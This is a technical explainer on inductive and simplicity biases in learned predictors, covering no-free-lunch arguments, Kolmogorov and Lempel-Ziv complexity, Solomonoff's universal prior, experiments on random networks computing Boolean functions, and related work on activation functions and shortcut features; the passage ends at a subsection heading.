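# Simplicity Bias and Inductive Priors in Learned World Models

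## What a predictor's prior is and how simplicity is defined

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. Every predictor has one. For example, the term after 1, 2, 4 is 8 if each term doubles the one before it, and 7 if the steps grow by one each time (add 1, add 2, add 3). Both rules fit the three numbers exactly, so a person or neural network that answers 8 has relied on something besides the data.

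The two rules also have different world models. A world model is the internal account of states and their dynamics that a predictor uses, or would need, to predict its observations. For doubling, the state is the latest term, and the dynamics multiply it by two. For growing steps, the state must include both the latest term and the size of the last step. Both world models fit the first three numbers, so the observations can't distinguish them until a fourth number arrives.

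In Bayesian statistics, a predictor's prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before it sees the data, and its posterior is the weight it gives each one afterward. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Doubling and growing steps both gave 1, 2, 4 a probability of one, so prior odds of 50 to 1 for doubling remain 50 to 1 in the posterior. When hypotheses fit the data equally well, the prior determines the prediction. A neural network has no explicit list of weighted hypotheses, so researchers have to infer its "prior" from its outputs, or from how often random network weights produce a given function.

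Researchers commonly conjecture that neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning an inductive bias toward rules that are simple under a stated measure of complexity. The usual theoretical benchmark is a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which covers every computer program and gives shorter ones more weight.

### No free lunch

A predictor needs a bias that suits the world to succeed on unseen data, because no bias is good for every target. Suppose a target function maps n inputs to k possible outputs, and we know its values at m of the inputs. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with those values, and at any unseen input, $k^{n-m-1}$ of them take each possible value. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in arithmetic modulo 19. A function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict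 its value at 0. The identity function f(x) = x fits these points and gives 0, while the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them and gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit in all, some 15 quintillion for each possible value at 0, so a predictor that starts with equal weight on every function still has only a one in 19 chance of being right after seeing the data. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner beats another on unseen inputs, and in yes-or-no problems they all average 50%. David Wolpert proved the best-known version of this no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, which measures how well the learner lines up with the distribution of targets.

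How much this matters depends on whether the average over all targets is meaningful. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption that all targets are equally likely absurd for real situations, since nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is equally likely to be white. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, quantify this objection. Uniform sampling almost always produces data with no pattern to find, because fewer than two strings in a million have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. They found that the labels in real datasets, by contrast, compress well when trained networks are used as the compressors.

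Ebtekar and colleagues accept the observation but ask what justifies extrapolating from it. Past success alone is not enough, because learning which problems to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies there. A record of every function met so far is compatible with any next function. This seems right as a point about justification, but it matters less for measurement, because experiments can measure a trained predictor's bias whatever justifies it.

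### Where a bias can sit

A bias can enter a trained model at several stages, and experiments that look alike can be probing different ones.

One source of a predictor's prior is the network's architecture at random initialisation. Before any training, an experimenter can draw the network's weights at random and record which function it computes. If some functions turn up far more often than others, the architecture and the sampling of weights already favour them. The training procedure is a second source. Many settings of the weights fit the same data, and the optimiser, the stopping time and any penalty on large weights together determine which of them training reaches. The training data are a third source. They favour rules that were useful across the examples, and can favour a wrong rule if it happened to work on all of them. Finally, a trained model may do in-context learning, which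 means it adapts to a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay unchanged. In this case, the result of training serves as the prior, and the model updates on the examples in the prompt.

The sources of a model's simplicity bias are hard to tell apart from its behaviour alone, but comparing trained and untrained models helps. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on number sequences whose complexity they could measure exactly in small languages they had designed. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to simpler sequences, and its more capable versions showed a stronger bias. Randomly initialised GPT models, which had seen no data, also favoured simpler sequences, so training data cannot be the only source of the bias, although it may well have strengthened it.

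The no-free-lunch count supports a similar conclusion. Fitting the training data, however rich, doesn't logically determine how a model behaves on unseen inputs, so Ebtekar and colleagues infer that good generalisation must depend partly on the architecture or the training algorithm. They cite a theorem by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) showing that, in wide feedforward networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of weight space. Sampling weights at random until they fit the data will therefore tend to produce such a function. Whether the same holds for all short programs, and what it implies for gradient descent, remains open.

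### Measures of simplicity

Testing for simplicity requires a definition of it. In the example modulo 19, choosing the function with the lowest polynomial degree gives the identity function. But polynomial degree is a very poor measure of simplicity for the function that rounds a number down to the nearest ten, which most programmers would also call simple. Five measures of simplicity recur in work on trained predictors.

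Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object x on a chosen universal machine. This machine, or the programming language that stands in for it, is called the reference machine. A million zeros have low K because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have K close to a million because no program much shorter than the list itself is likely to produce them. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. No algorithm computes K in general. A compressor can give an upper bound on an object's K, but a shorter program may exist even if the compressor can't shrink the object further.

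Lempel-Ziv complexity is a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, K, that counts the distinct patterns in a string. One standard version scans the string from left to right and cuts it each time the current stretch stops being a copy of something earlier. The 16-bit string 0101010101010101 yields three pieces (0, then 1, then the rest, which is a continued copy), while 0001101001000101 yields six. Researchers often multiply the count by the logarithm of the string's length to express it in bits. The measure detects little besides repetition. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has low K because a short program produces it, but its Lempel-Ziv complexity is close to that of coin flips.

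Sensitivity applies to Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time, and it is often averaged over all inputs. A constant function has sensitivity 0 everywhere, while a function that copies its first input bit has sensitivity 1 everywhere.

Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), description length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data given that hypothesis. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes-or-no labels. A 50-bit rule that gets 20 of them wrong needs about 138 more bits to say which 20, for a total of 188. A 300-bit rule with no errors takes 300 bits, and listing the labels takes 1,000, so the imperfect rule is best under MDL. For a probabilistic predictor, the number of bits needed to state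 the data is its log-loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Goldblum and colleagues use this to put an upper bound on the complexity of real labels, since the log-loss of a trained network plus the network's compressed size is the length of a complete description of the labels.

A network's weight norm is usually the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and a training penalty called weight decay pushes it down. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function at different norms, so this measure of a function's complexity uses the smallest norm at which the architecture can compute it.

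These measures can disagree badly. Among Boolean functions of 20 bits, parity outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd. A one-line program computes it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but flipping any bit of any input changes the output, so its sensitivity is 20, the maximum. For comparison, consider a function whose 1,048,576 outputs are each chosen by a coin toss. Its shortest program is almost certainly about a million bits long, since it has to contain the whole table of outputs, but its average sensitivity is only about 10, because each flip changes the output half the time. Parity is therefore much simpler than the random function by program length, but twice as complex by sensitivity. A learner that fails on parity and does slightly better on less sensitive functions has a simplicity bias if simplicity means low sensitivity, but the opposite bias if it means a short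 program.

More generally, any prior counts as a simplicity bias under some code. Given a prior ν, one can construct a code that spends about log₂(1/ν(x)) bits on each object x, so the objects the prior favours have short descriptions. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) and Ebtekar and colleagues both make this point but draw different conclusions from it. For a finding of simplicity bias to be informative, the measure of simplicity must at least be chosen before the predictor's preferences are known.

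### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's proposal is to take the measure from computation itself. Fix a universal machine U that reads a program bit by bit and writes an output it can never erase. Feed it fair coin flips as its program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2 to the power of minus |p|, so

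$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum runs over minimal programs, those with no shorter beginning that already makes the machine write x, so that no run of coin flips counts twice. To predict the next bit b after x, divide one such sum by another:

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

The denominator includes every program consistent with the past, and the numerator includes only those that output b next. Some programs output x and then nothing more, so the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) describes the standard fix, which is to rescale them. Restricting the predictor to bit strings loses little generality. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a classification problem becomes a sequence if one alternates the items with their labels and asks for the next label.

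A program's weight falls steeply as its length grows. Suppose that on some machine the shortest program for the doubling rule is 30 bits long and the shortest for growing steps is 40 (the lengths are invented). Their weights are 2⁻³⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰, a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If these were the only programs, the predictor would give 8 a probability of 99.9% after seeing 1, 2, 4. A fourth term of 7 would still rule out the doubling rule immediately, because that rule gives 7 a probability of zero.

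Hypotheses that assign probabilities lose weight more gradually. Suppose the short program is "every bit is a fair coin flip" and a program 10 bits longer is "0 and 1 alternate". Each bit that fits the alternating pattern has probability one half under the coin and one under the pattern, so it doubles the odds for the pattern. After 10 such bits the two programs have equal weight, and after 20 the odds favor the pattern by 1,024 to 1. However long the sequence continues, a predictor that mixes the two in proportion to these weights has a total log-loss at most about 10 bits higher than a predictor that assumed the pattern from the start.

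That last fact generalises. A mixture has dominance over its components: its total log-loss exceeds that of any component by at most a fixed number of bits. M is, up to a constant factor, a mixture over all sources of data that a program can simulate. Let μ be any computable source, meaning a probability distribution over sequences that a program can calculate, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. With probability about 2 to the power of minus K(μ), the coin flips that drive the machine will spell out that program, and from there on the machine writes x with probability μ(x). So M(x) is at least the product of the two, up to a constant factor, and taking logarithms gives

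$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu) + c.$$

The excess log-loss is at most about K(μ) bits, on every sequence and at every length. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also bounds the expected squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities. Their sum over the whole infinite sequence stays below ½ ln 2 times K(μ), up to a constant. For a 100-bit source, that is about 35. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. M makes finitely many errors on a deterministic computable sequence, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* also shows.

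The bound can be very loose. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) consider a source whose first observation carries 3·2²¹ bits, about six million, so the standard bound permits millions of errors. After that observation, only the complexity of the source given what M has already seen matters for future errors. In their example this is close to zero, so M makes only a few more errors. Their conditional bound is arguably the better guide to a predictor that starts a task after a long history of observations.

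### Short programs and many programs

M adds up the weights of all the programs that fit, so a hypothesis can get its weight from one short program or from many longer ones. In the doubling example, 1,024 different 40-bit programs that all continued with 7 would together have the same weight as the single 30-bit program.

For finite strings, the two approaches are equivalent up to an additive constant. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program outputs exactly x and halts. By the coding theorem, which *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) restates, −log₂ m(x) equals K(x) up to an additive constant. For example, if 1,024 programs of 40 bits each print the same string, then some program of 30 bits, give or take the constant, also prints it.

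It is less clear whether the coding theorem extends from strings to whole hypotheses, and Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives reasons to doubt it. The theorem's proof runs all programs in parallel and notes which of them print x. For hypotheses, one would have to check whether two programs define the same distribution on every possible input, and no general procedure does that. Lang also argues that the share of random code yielding a given hypothesis changes with the reference machine by more than a constant factor, whereas weights based on K do not. The resulting predictions agree up to a constant either way. The distinction still matters for neural networks, where the natural quantity to measure is the share of random weight settings that yield a function. This share is a probability, and relating it to program length requires a further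 argument.

### Three limits and a computable relative

M cannot be computed exactly, because evaluating the sum requires knowing which programs will eventually write x, and the halting problem means that no procedure can decide this in general. M(x) can be approximated from below by running more programs for longer. The predictions are harder to approximate than M itself because they are ratios. Sterkenburg proves that no method can approximate them steadily from below. Successive estimates do converge, but a later one need not be closer than an earlier one, and nobody can tell how close any estimate is.

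A second limit is that K(x) depends on the choice of reference machine. By the invariance theorem, switching from one universal machine to another changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for one machine written for the other. The constant does not depend on x, so it becomes negligible for very long strings, but for short programs it can determine which hypothesis counts as simpler. If the interpreter takes 300 bits, a 10-bit difference between two hypotheses, which gives prior odds of 1,024 to 1 on one machine, may vanish or reverse on the other. Sterkenburg separates two readings of the theorem. If the two machines are fixed, the complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, machines can be chosen to make the gap as large as one likes. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus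 Hutter that any course of action in any environment is optimal under some universal machine.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by no longer looking for a neutral machine. They give the universal machine access to everything the observer already has (code libraries, datasets, the web) and measure program length relative to that. They then prove that another predictor can beat the resulting version of M only to the extent that that predictor's code contains information about the data which the observer lacked. Simplicity now depends on what the observer already has, so two observers can disagree about it. Sterkenburg is not persuaded that the ideal guides practice at all, because for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a cut-off on running time so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. He builds on this point when he objects to likening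 the priors of neural networks to the universal prior.

The third limit comes from the diagonal argument. It goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Suppose a computable predictor dominates all computable predictors. We can construct a sequence that it predicts badly by always choosing a next bit to which it gave probability one half or less. The predictor then incurs at least one bit of log-loss at every step, so at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 steps. But the sequence is computable because the predictor is, so some other computable predictor predicts it perfectly and incurs no loss. The gap between their losses grows without bound, which contradicts dominance. Mixing the second predictor into the first does not help, because the resulting mixture is also computable and the same construction works against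 it. The argument does not apply to M only because M is uncomputable.

Every trained network is a computable predictor, so none can have dominance, in the strict sense, over all computable predictors. This doesn't show that a large network does badly on any sequence with a short program, because the obvious program for the sequence it predicts badly contains the network's weights and may be many billions of bits long.

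Some relatives of M are computable. The best known is the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. It penalizes a program by its length in bits plus the logarithm of the time allowed. A 30-bit program that needs 2²⁰ steps has a penalty of 50, and a 40-bit program that needs 2⁵ steps has a penalty of 45, so the prior favors the longer program. Its predictions are weaker than M's in theory. But a prior with a time penalty is arguably the fairer comparison for a network that uses a fixed amount of computation on each prediction, because such a network cannot run a short, slow program to its end. A computer can even evaluate a prior exactly if the prior sets hard limits on program length and running time.

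### Four claims of resemblance

Researchers who write that a trained predictor resembles the universal prior may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The mildest claim is that the predictor prefers simple hypotheses. This claim requires a measure of simplicity chosen in advance, for the reason given above about codes, but it doesn't specify how strong the preference is. A predictor that favours functions of low sensitivity would qualify, regardless of how it weighted short programs.

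A stronger claim is that the weights fall exponentially with program length, halving for each extra bit. Many simplicity biases do not follow this pattern. If weight were proportional to one over length, the odds of a 30-bit program over a 40-bit one would be only 4 to 3, compared with 1,024 to 1 under the universal prior. Weights can also fall exponentially but at a different rate from the universal prior. If they fell by a factor of 2^0.3 per bit, the odds would be 8 to 1. An experimenter who reports only a correlation between complexity and probability has not measured this rate.

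Dominance concerns total loss and does not require a preference for simplicity. A mixture dominates every component that has positive weight, and the weight only determines how many more bits the mixture may lose than that component. Sterkenburg argues that dominance is what makes Solomonoff's predictor reliable, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, adds. Since no computable predictor can dominate all the others, it makes sense to claim dominance for a network only relative to a restricted class of sources. The test is whether the network's excess log-loss over the true source levels off or keeps growing as the sequence gets longer.

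Independence from the reference machine is the hardest of the four to satisfy, and M itself satisfies it only up to a constant. If a preference appears when program length is measured in one language but disappears in another, it may depend more on the language than on the predictor. Experimenters can check this by recomputing the lengths in a second language and seeing whether the predictor's preferences still match them. For hypotheses only tens of bits long, the constant is large enough that they may not.

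## Random networks computing Boolean functions

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured which functions untrained networks compute most often, using Boolean functions small enough to write out in full. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues extended the experiment by weakening this bias to test whether the networks would then generalise worse.

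The networks take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so listing a function's outputs in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string that identifies it. (With two input bits, the strings would have four digits, and 0110 would be the function that outputs 1 only when the two bits differ.) Mingard and colleagues drew every weight at random from a normal distribution, ran the network on all 128 inputs, and recorded 1 where its output was positive and 0 elsewhere. They did this 100 million times, mostly with networks of 10 layers and 40 units per layer, then plotted each string's frequency against its Lempel-Ziv complexity.

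There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same string twice. The networks instead produced some strings over and over, and these had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The probabilities stay under a ceiling that falls exponentially with complexity:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}.$$

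Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the Lempel-Ziv estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f.

### From weights to functions

Random weights can favour some functions even in a network with a single unit. Suppose the unit receives one bit x and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, with w and b drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The output at x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the output at x = 1 depends on the sign of w + b. These two conditions divide the plane with axes w and b into four wedges, one for each function of one bit. The wedges for "always 0" and "always 1" span 135 degrees each, while those for copying and negating the bit span 45 degrees each. Each constant function therefore has probability 3/8, and copying and negating have probability 1/8 each, whereas a uniform choice among the four functions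 would give each a probability of 1/4.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues named this assignment of a function to every setting of the weights the parameter-function map. Many settings lead to the same function, and the prior probability of f is the volume of the region that leads to it, weighted by the distribution p from which the experimenter draws the weights θ:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\text{the network with weights } \theta \text{ computes } f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

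These volumes act as a Bayesian prior. If random networks that mislabel any training example are discarded, the remaining functions keep the same proportions relative to one another, just as hypotheses that fit the data equally well keep their prior odds under Bayes' rule.

The exponential bound is only an upper limit, and some simple functions have probabilities far below it. In 100 million draws from a five-bit version of the experiment, Mingard and colleagues never saw the string that repeats 1001 eight times. This string represents the rule "output 1 if the last two bits agree". It has low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and most people would call it simple too. The rule is the negation of two-bit parity. Parity over all the bits is also hard, and trained networks can do worse than chance on it.

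Mingard and colleagues report similar results with complexity measures other than Lempel-Ziv, including the size of the shortest Boolean expression and the sensitivity of the function. This suggests that the pattern is not an artefact of the Lempel-Ziv measure. They note that a sufficiently convoluted ordering of the inputs would give different complexities, although describing that ordering would take extra bits.

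### How steep the preference has to be

Each complex function is improbable under these priors, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones. Roughly 2^K strings have complexity K. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability while doubling the number of functions, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 30. If the probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), a function of complexity 20 is still 2⁹⁰ times as probable as one of complexity 120. But the functions of complexity 120 together are 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as probable as those of complexity 20, so a random draw will nearly always be complex.

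For networks with a narrow distribution of weights, Mingard and colleagues found that the total probability was nearly the same at every complexity level, as it should be if the two effects cancel. To weaken the preference for simple functions, they used networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function (the non-linear function that each unit applies to its summed input), and raised the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to as much as 8. With small weights, signals from different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, which physicists call the ordered regime. With large weights, each layer amplifies small differences, and after many layers two inputs that differ in a single bit can produce unrelated signals. This is the chaotic regime. In the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips, so every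 function is equally likely and the simplicity bias disappears.

The network with standard deviation 8 was well short of that limit. Its simplest functions were still an estimated 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But it produced mostly complex functions, because there are so many more of them and the bias toward simple functions was no longer strong enough to make up for this.

This made a large difference after training. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the networks with narrow weights made far fewer errors. Their most common solution was typically simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks usually found a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴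 functions consistent with the training data did no better than chance.

Another experiment discarded every function above a complexity cap. The uniform learner's error grew steadily as the cap rose past the target's complexity, but the error of the network with narrow weights hardly changed. This suggests that the network's prior already gave little weight to overly complex functions.

Wider weights also change where training starts, so worse generalisation doesn't by itself show that the prior is responsible. Stronger evidence comes from Mingard and colleagues, who predicted the results of training from the prior. At each level of complexity, they took the five functions closest to the target and calculated the chance that such functions would fit a random training set. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in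 850. They then multiplied this chance by the prior probability of that level of complexity. The products closely matched the distribution of complexities among the functions that trained networks found, for three targets, several training set sizes and both weight scales.

They saw a similar pattern on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), where a wider spread of weights and more layers both made generalisation worse. They couldn't calculate the likelihoods for networks of this size, so the image results don't test the theory in the same way.

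One can also rank functions by how often they appear, which doesn't require measuring complexity. About 2^K functions have complexity up to K, so a function of complexity K should have a rank of around 2^K, and a probability of 2^(−K) is then about one over the rank. This is Zipf's law, best known from word frequencies. If the probabilities of all 2¹²⁸ functions add up to one, the most common function should have a probability of about 1/(128 ln 2), or 1.1% of all draws. In his Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) describes Zipf's law as a universal pattern in the priors of neural networks and argues that efficient learning requires it. He argues that a flatter prior guarantees some error on unseen inputs, while a steeper one underfits many targets. He also argues that Solomonoff's prior asymptotically follows Zipf's law.

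Zipf's law describes how steeply a prior's probabilities fall with rank, but it doesn't determine which functions rank highest. A prior that ranked the most complex functions highest could also follow it, so the complexity measurements are still needed to show that the prior favours simple functions.

### Whether training follows the prior

Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Nobody trains them by drawing random weights until some fit, and SGD could in principle have a strong bias of its own toward some of the functions that fit.

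In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Louis compared two probabilities for each function: how often SGD reaches it from different random starts, and how often random weights that fit the training data produce it. Sampling such weights directly is infeasible for realistic networks, so they estimated the second probability, the Bayesian one, with Gaussian processes, which describe the behaviour of very wide networks. The two probabilities were close for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on two image datasets and one dataset of film reviews. The 2023 work found the same close agreement for seven-bit Boolean functions.

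If this holds generally, SGD is mostly a fast way of finding functions that already occupy a lot of weight space. There is also evidence that the optimiser plays a larger role. For linear models on data that a line can separate, gradient descent provably converges to the line with the widest margin, even though many other lines also give zero error. Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that training on small batches improved accuracy on unseen data by up to 5% compared with large batches.

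Mingard and colleagues reply by separating two questions. The first is why a network with enough capacity to memorise random labels generalises at all, and the second is how to make a network that already generalises do better. They accept that SGD matters for the second question. On the first, they point out that Gaussian processes, which don't use SGD, generalise nearly as well as the corresponding networks. They argue that to show SGD is the main cause, someone would have to find other optimisers that also reach zero training error but generalise much worse.

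A 5% gain does seem too small to explain the difference between chance and good performance. But Mingard is more cautious in his thesis about the agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling. He finds that the two approximately agree for wide networks, but not when networks learn features, meaning that training substantially changes their internal representations of the inputs. Very wide networks in the Gaussian-process limit don't learn features at all, so a comparison with that limit is least informative about the networks whose representations change most.

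Mingard's thesis also proves that a certain kind of discrete network corresponds exactly to Boolean formulas in disjunctive normal form (AND-clauses joined by OR). Random networks of this kind are exponentially biased towards functions with short formulas. Training with weight decay clearly adds to this bias, because a function's minimum weight norm tracks the length of its shortest formula, and it significantly improves generalisation. Formula length also distinguishes parity from other functions with short programs, since seven-bit parity needs 64 clauses of seven variables each, and no seven-bit function needs more.

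### Activation functions and tasks that need a different bias

Damien Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks in 2024 and concluded that simplicity bias depends heavily on the activation function. The bias can therefore differ even among ordinary networks, without the chaotic settings that practitioners avoid. They found that the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, was critical to the simplicity bias of typical architectures. Width affected which functions a network could represent but not which ones it was biased toward.

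Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), then looked for tasks where this bias does harm. They replaced ReLU with an adjustable curve of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round used new initial weights and a new split of the data, so that the curve would suit the task rather than one network. They measured the complexity of the trained networks by how much the output rises and falls along straight lines between data points.

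Learning the activation function improved image classification little. Starting from ReLU, the search arrived at a curve very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU already in wide use. Networks were then trained to output the class as a number, so that a picture of a seven should produce the value 7. On this task, with the same images, learned activations did much better than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

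They found the same on other kinds of data. On 16 tabular datasets, plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and for some it was low enough that ReLU did quite well. On addition modulo 27, networks with learned activations converged about 10 times faster and showed almost no grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and succeeding on new examples. The activations learned for this task looked like sine waves, which makes sense because modular addition is periodic.

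These results support the view that architecture matters more than SGD for this bias, since the same kind of training gave more complex functions when the activation changed. Teney and colleagues also randomly perturbed the weights of trained networks. On one tabular dataset, the region of weight space around the most accurate network contained more complex functions than the regions around the others, as the volume account would predict. But they warn that simplicity is only one dimension of inductive bias. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

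This raises the question of whether one architecture could have a suitable bias for every task. Transformers, which underlie current language models, are the obvious candidate. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) optimised the non-linear parts of small transformers for one dataset, froze them, and trained new models with them on other datasets. Changes that helped on every dataset would mean that the standard design is suboptimal in general, while changes that helped only on the original task would mean that the tasks need different biases.

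On two algorithmic tasks, four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, the modified transformers converged two to three times faster. On several tasks, results also varied much less between random seeds. Most of the benefit disappeared on other tasks, where many of the modified designs did worse than a standard transformer. The main exception was that the benefit carried over between ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed, which are nearly the same problem.

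On TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, by contrast, the modified designs usually improved next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point. The improvements transferred well between English datasets and computer code, although code gained somewhat more. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit language fairly well and algorithmic tasks badly. They acknowledge that their models are tiny compared with commercial ones and that the effects may vanish with more data. They also haven't yet tried optimising one design for several tasks at once, so the conflict between tasks may partly result from tuning for one at a time.

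In earlier work with simpler networks, Teney and colleagues learned one activation function for 22 algorithmic tasks together. They scored it on each task as a fraction of the best speed or accuracy that any activation had reached. It averaged 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU and 54.0% for activations learned on single tasks. So a bias can suit a family of related tasks more broadly than ReLU's does, though this is still far from a bias that suits all tasks.

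### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

According to Mingard and colleagues, the prior over Boolean functions resembles Solomonoff's in that it gives every function some weight and favors simpler functions exponentially. A network can't reproduce Solomonoff's prior, because networks are computable and that prior is not, and they leave open whether the connection is "superficial or profound". The abstract of the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), describes a bias that "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. But the preprint measured a nearly flat distribution over complexity, so "approximately" would be safer.

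Sterkenburg discusses this work and thinks the comparison adds very little. Any prior is a simplicity bias under some code, and he stresses that the code here comes from one popular family of compression algorithms. He grants that a match between the network's prior and such an algorithm is interesting and possibly significant, but he sees no useful sense in which the match makes the prior a stand-in for "the" universal prior. Even if the network's prior follows Lempel-Ziv complexity closely, the network lacks the dominance that makes Solomonoff's predictor reliable. He would rather ask which kinds of data the network's bias suits and on which kinds it fails.

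Part of this objection has a good answer, because the experimenters didn't construct the code to suit the network. Lempel-Ziv complexity dates from 1976 and wasn't designed for neural networks. Several other measures gave similar results, and weakening the bias made generalisation worse on exactly the targets that are simple by those measures. A code reverse-engineered from the network's outputs would not have predicted either result. So it is a substantive claim that these networks are biased towards simple functions, and that the bias is roughly exponential.

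However, the evidence for the exponential rate is weaker than the plots suggest. A sample of 100 million draws is only enough to estimate the probability of an individual function if that probability is above roughly one in 100 million, or 2⁻²⁷, and the full range extends below 2⁻¹²⁸. The nearly flat distribution over complexity helps because it constrains the average probability of functions at each level, but functions of equal complexity can still have very different probabilities, as the missing 1001 pattern shows.

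The experiments give much less support to stronger claims. A prior over finitely many functions can easily give every function nonzero probability. Even the uniform prior does this, and its total log-loss on all 128 labels is only 128 bits, yet it learns nothing. Testing dominance also requires checking whether a predictor's excess loss levels off as sequences get longer, which a fixed table of 128 outputs can't show.

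Agreement among several complexity measures is some evidence that the bias is independent of the reference machine, but parity is evidence against this. A universal prior based on any ordinary programming language would give parity a high weight because its program is so short, but the networks are bad at it. One could build a reference machine on which parity needs a long program, but that would mean fitting the machine to the network, which is Sterkenburg's complaint. The results of Teney and colleagues also suggest that the bias isn't independent, since changing the activation function is enough to change which functions count as simple for the network. These experiments support describing the networks as biased towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity, with known exceptions, but not as "universal".

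## Shortcut features and the amount of training data

In photographs, water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, so a classifier can do well by using only the background. Researchers call a clue like the background a shortcut or a spurious feature. It is easy to use and predicts the labels in the training data, but it fails on images that break the pattern, such as a duck on a lawn. The experiments with random networks compared rules that fit the training data equally well. A shortcut often fits somewhat worse than the rule it replaces, so we also need to know how much worse a simple rule can fit before a network learns a more complex one instead.

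Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that this depends on the amount of training data. They treat supervised learning as two-part compression under MDL, so a rule p of L(p) bits with an average log-loss of h(p) bits per label describes N labels in a total of

$$L(p) + N\,h(p).$$

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the dataset size N, so the advantage shifts from simple rules to accurate ones as N increases.

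### When a complex rule becomes worth its cost

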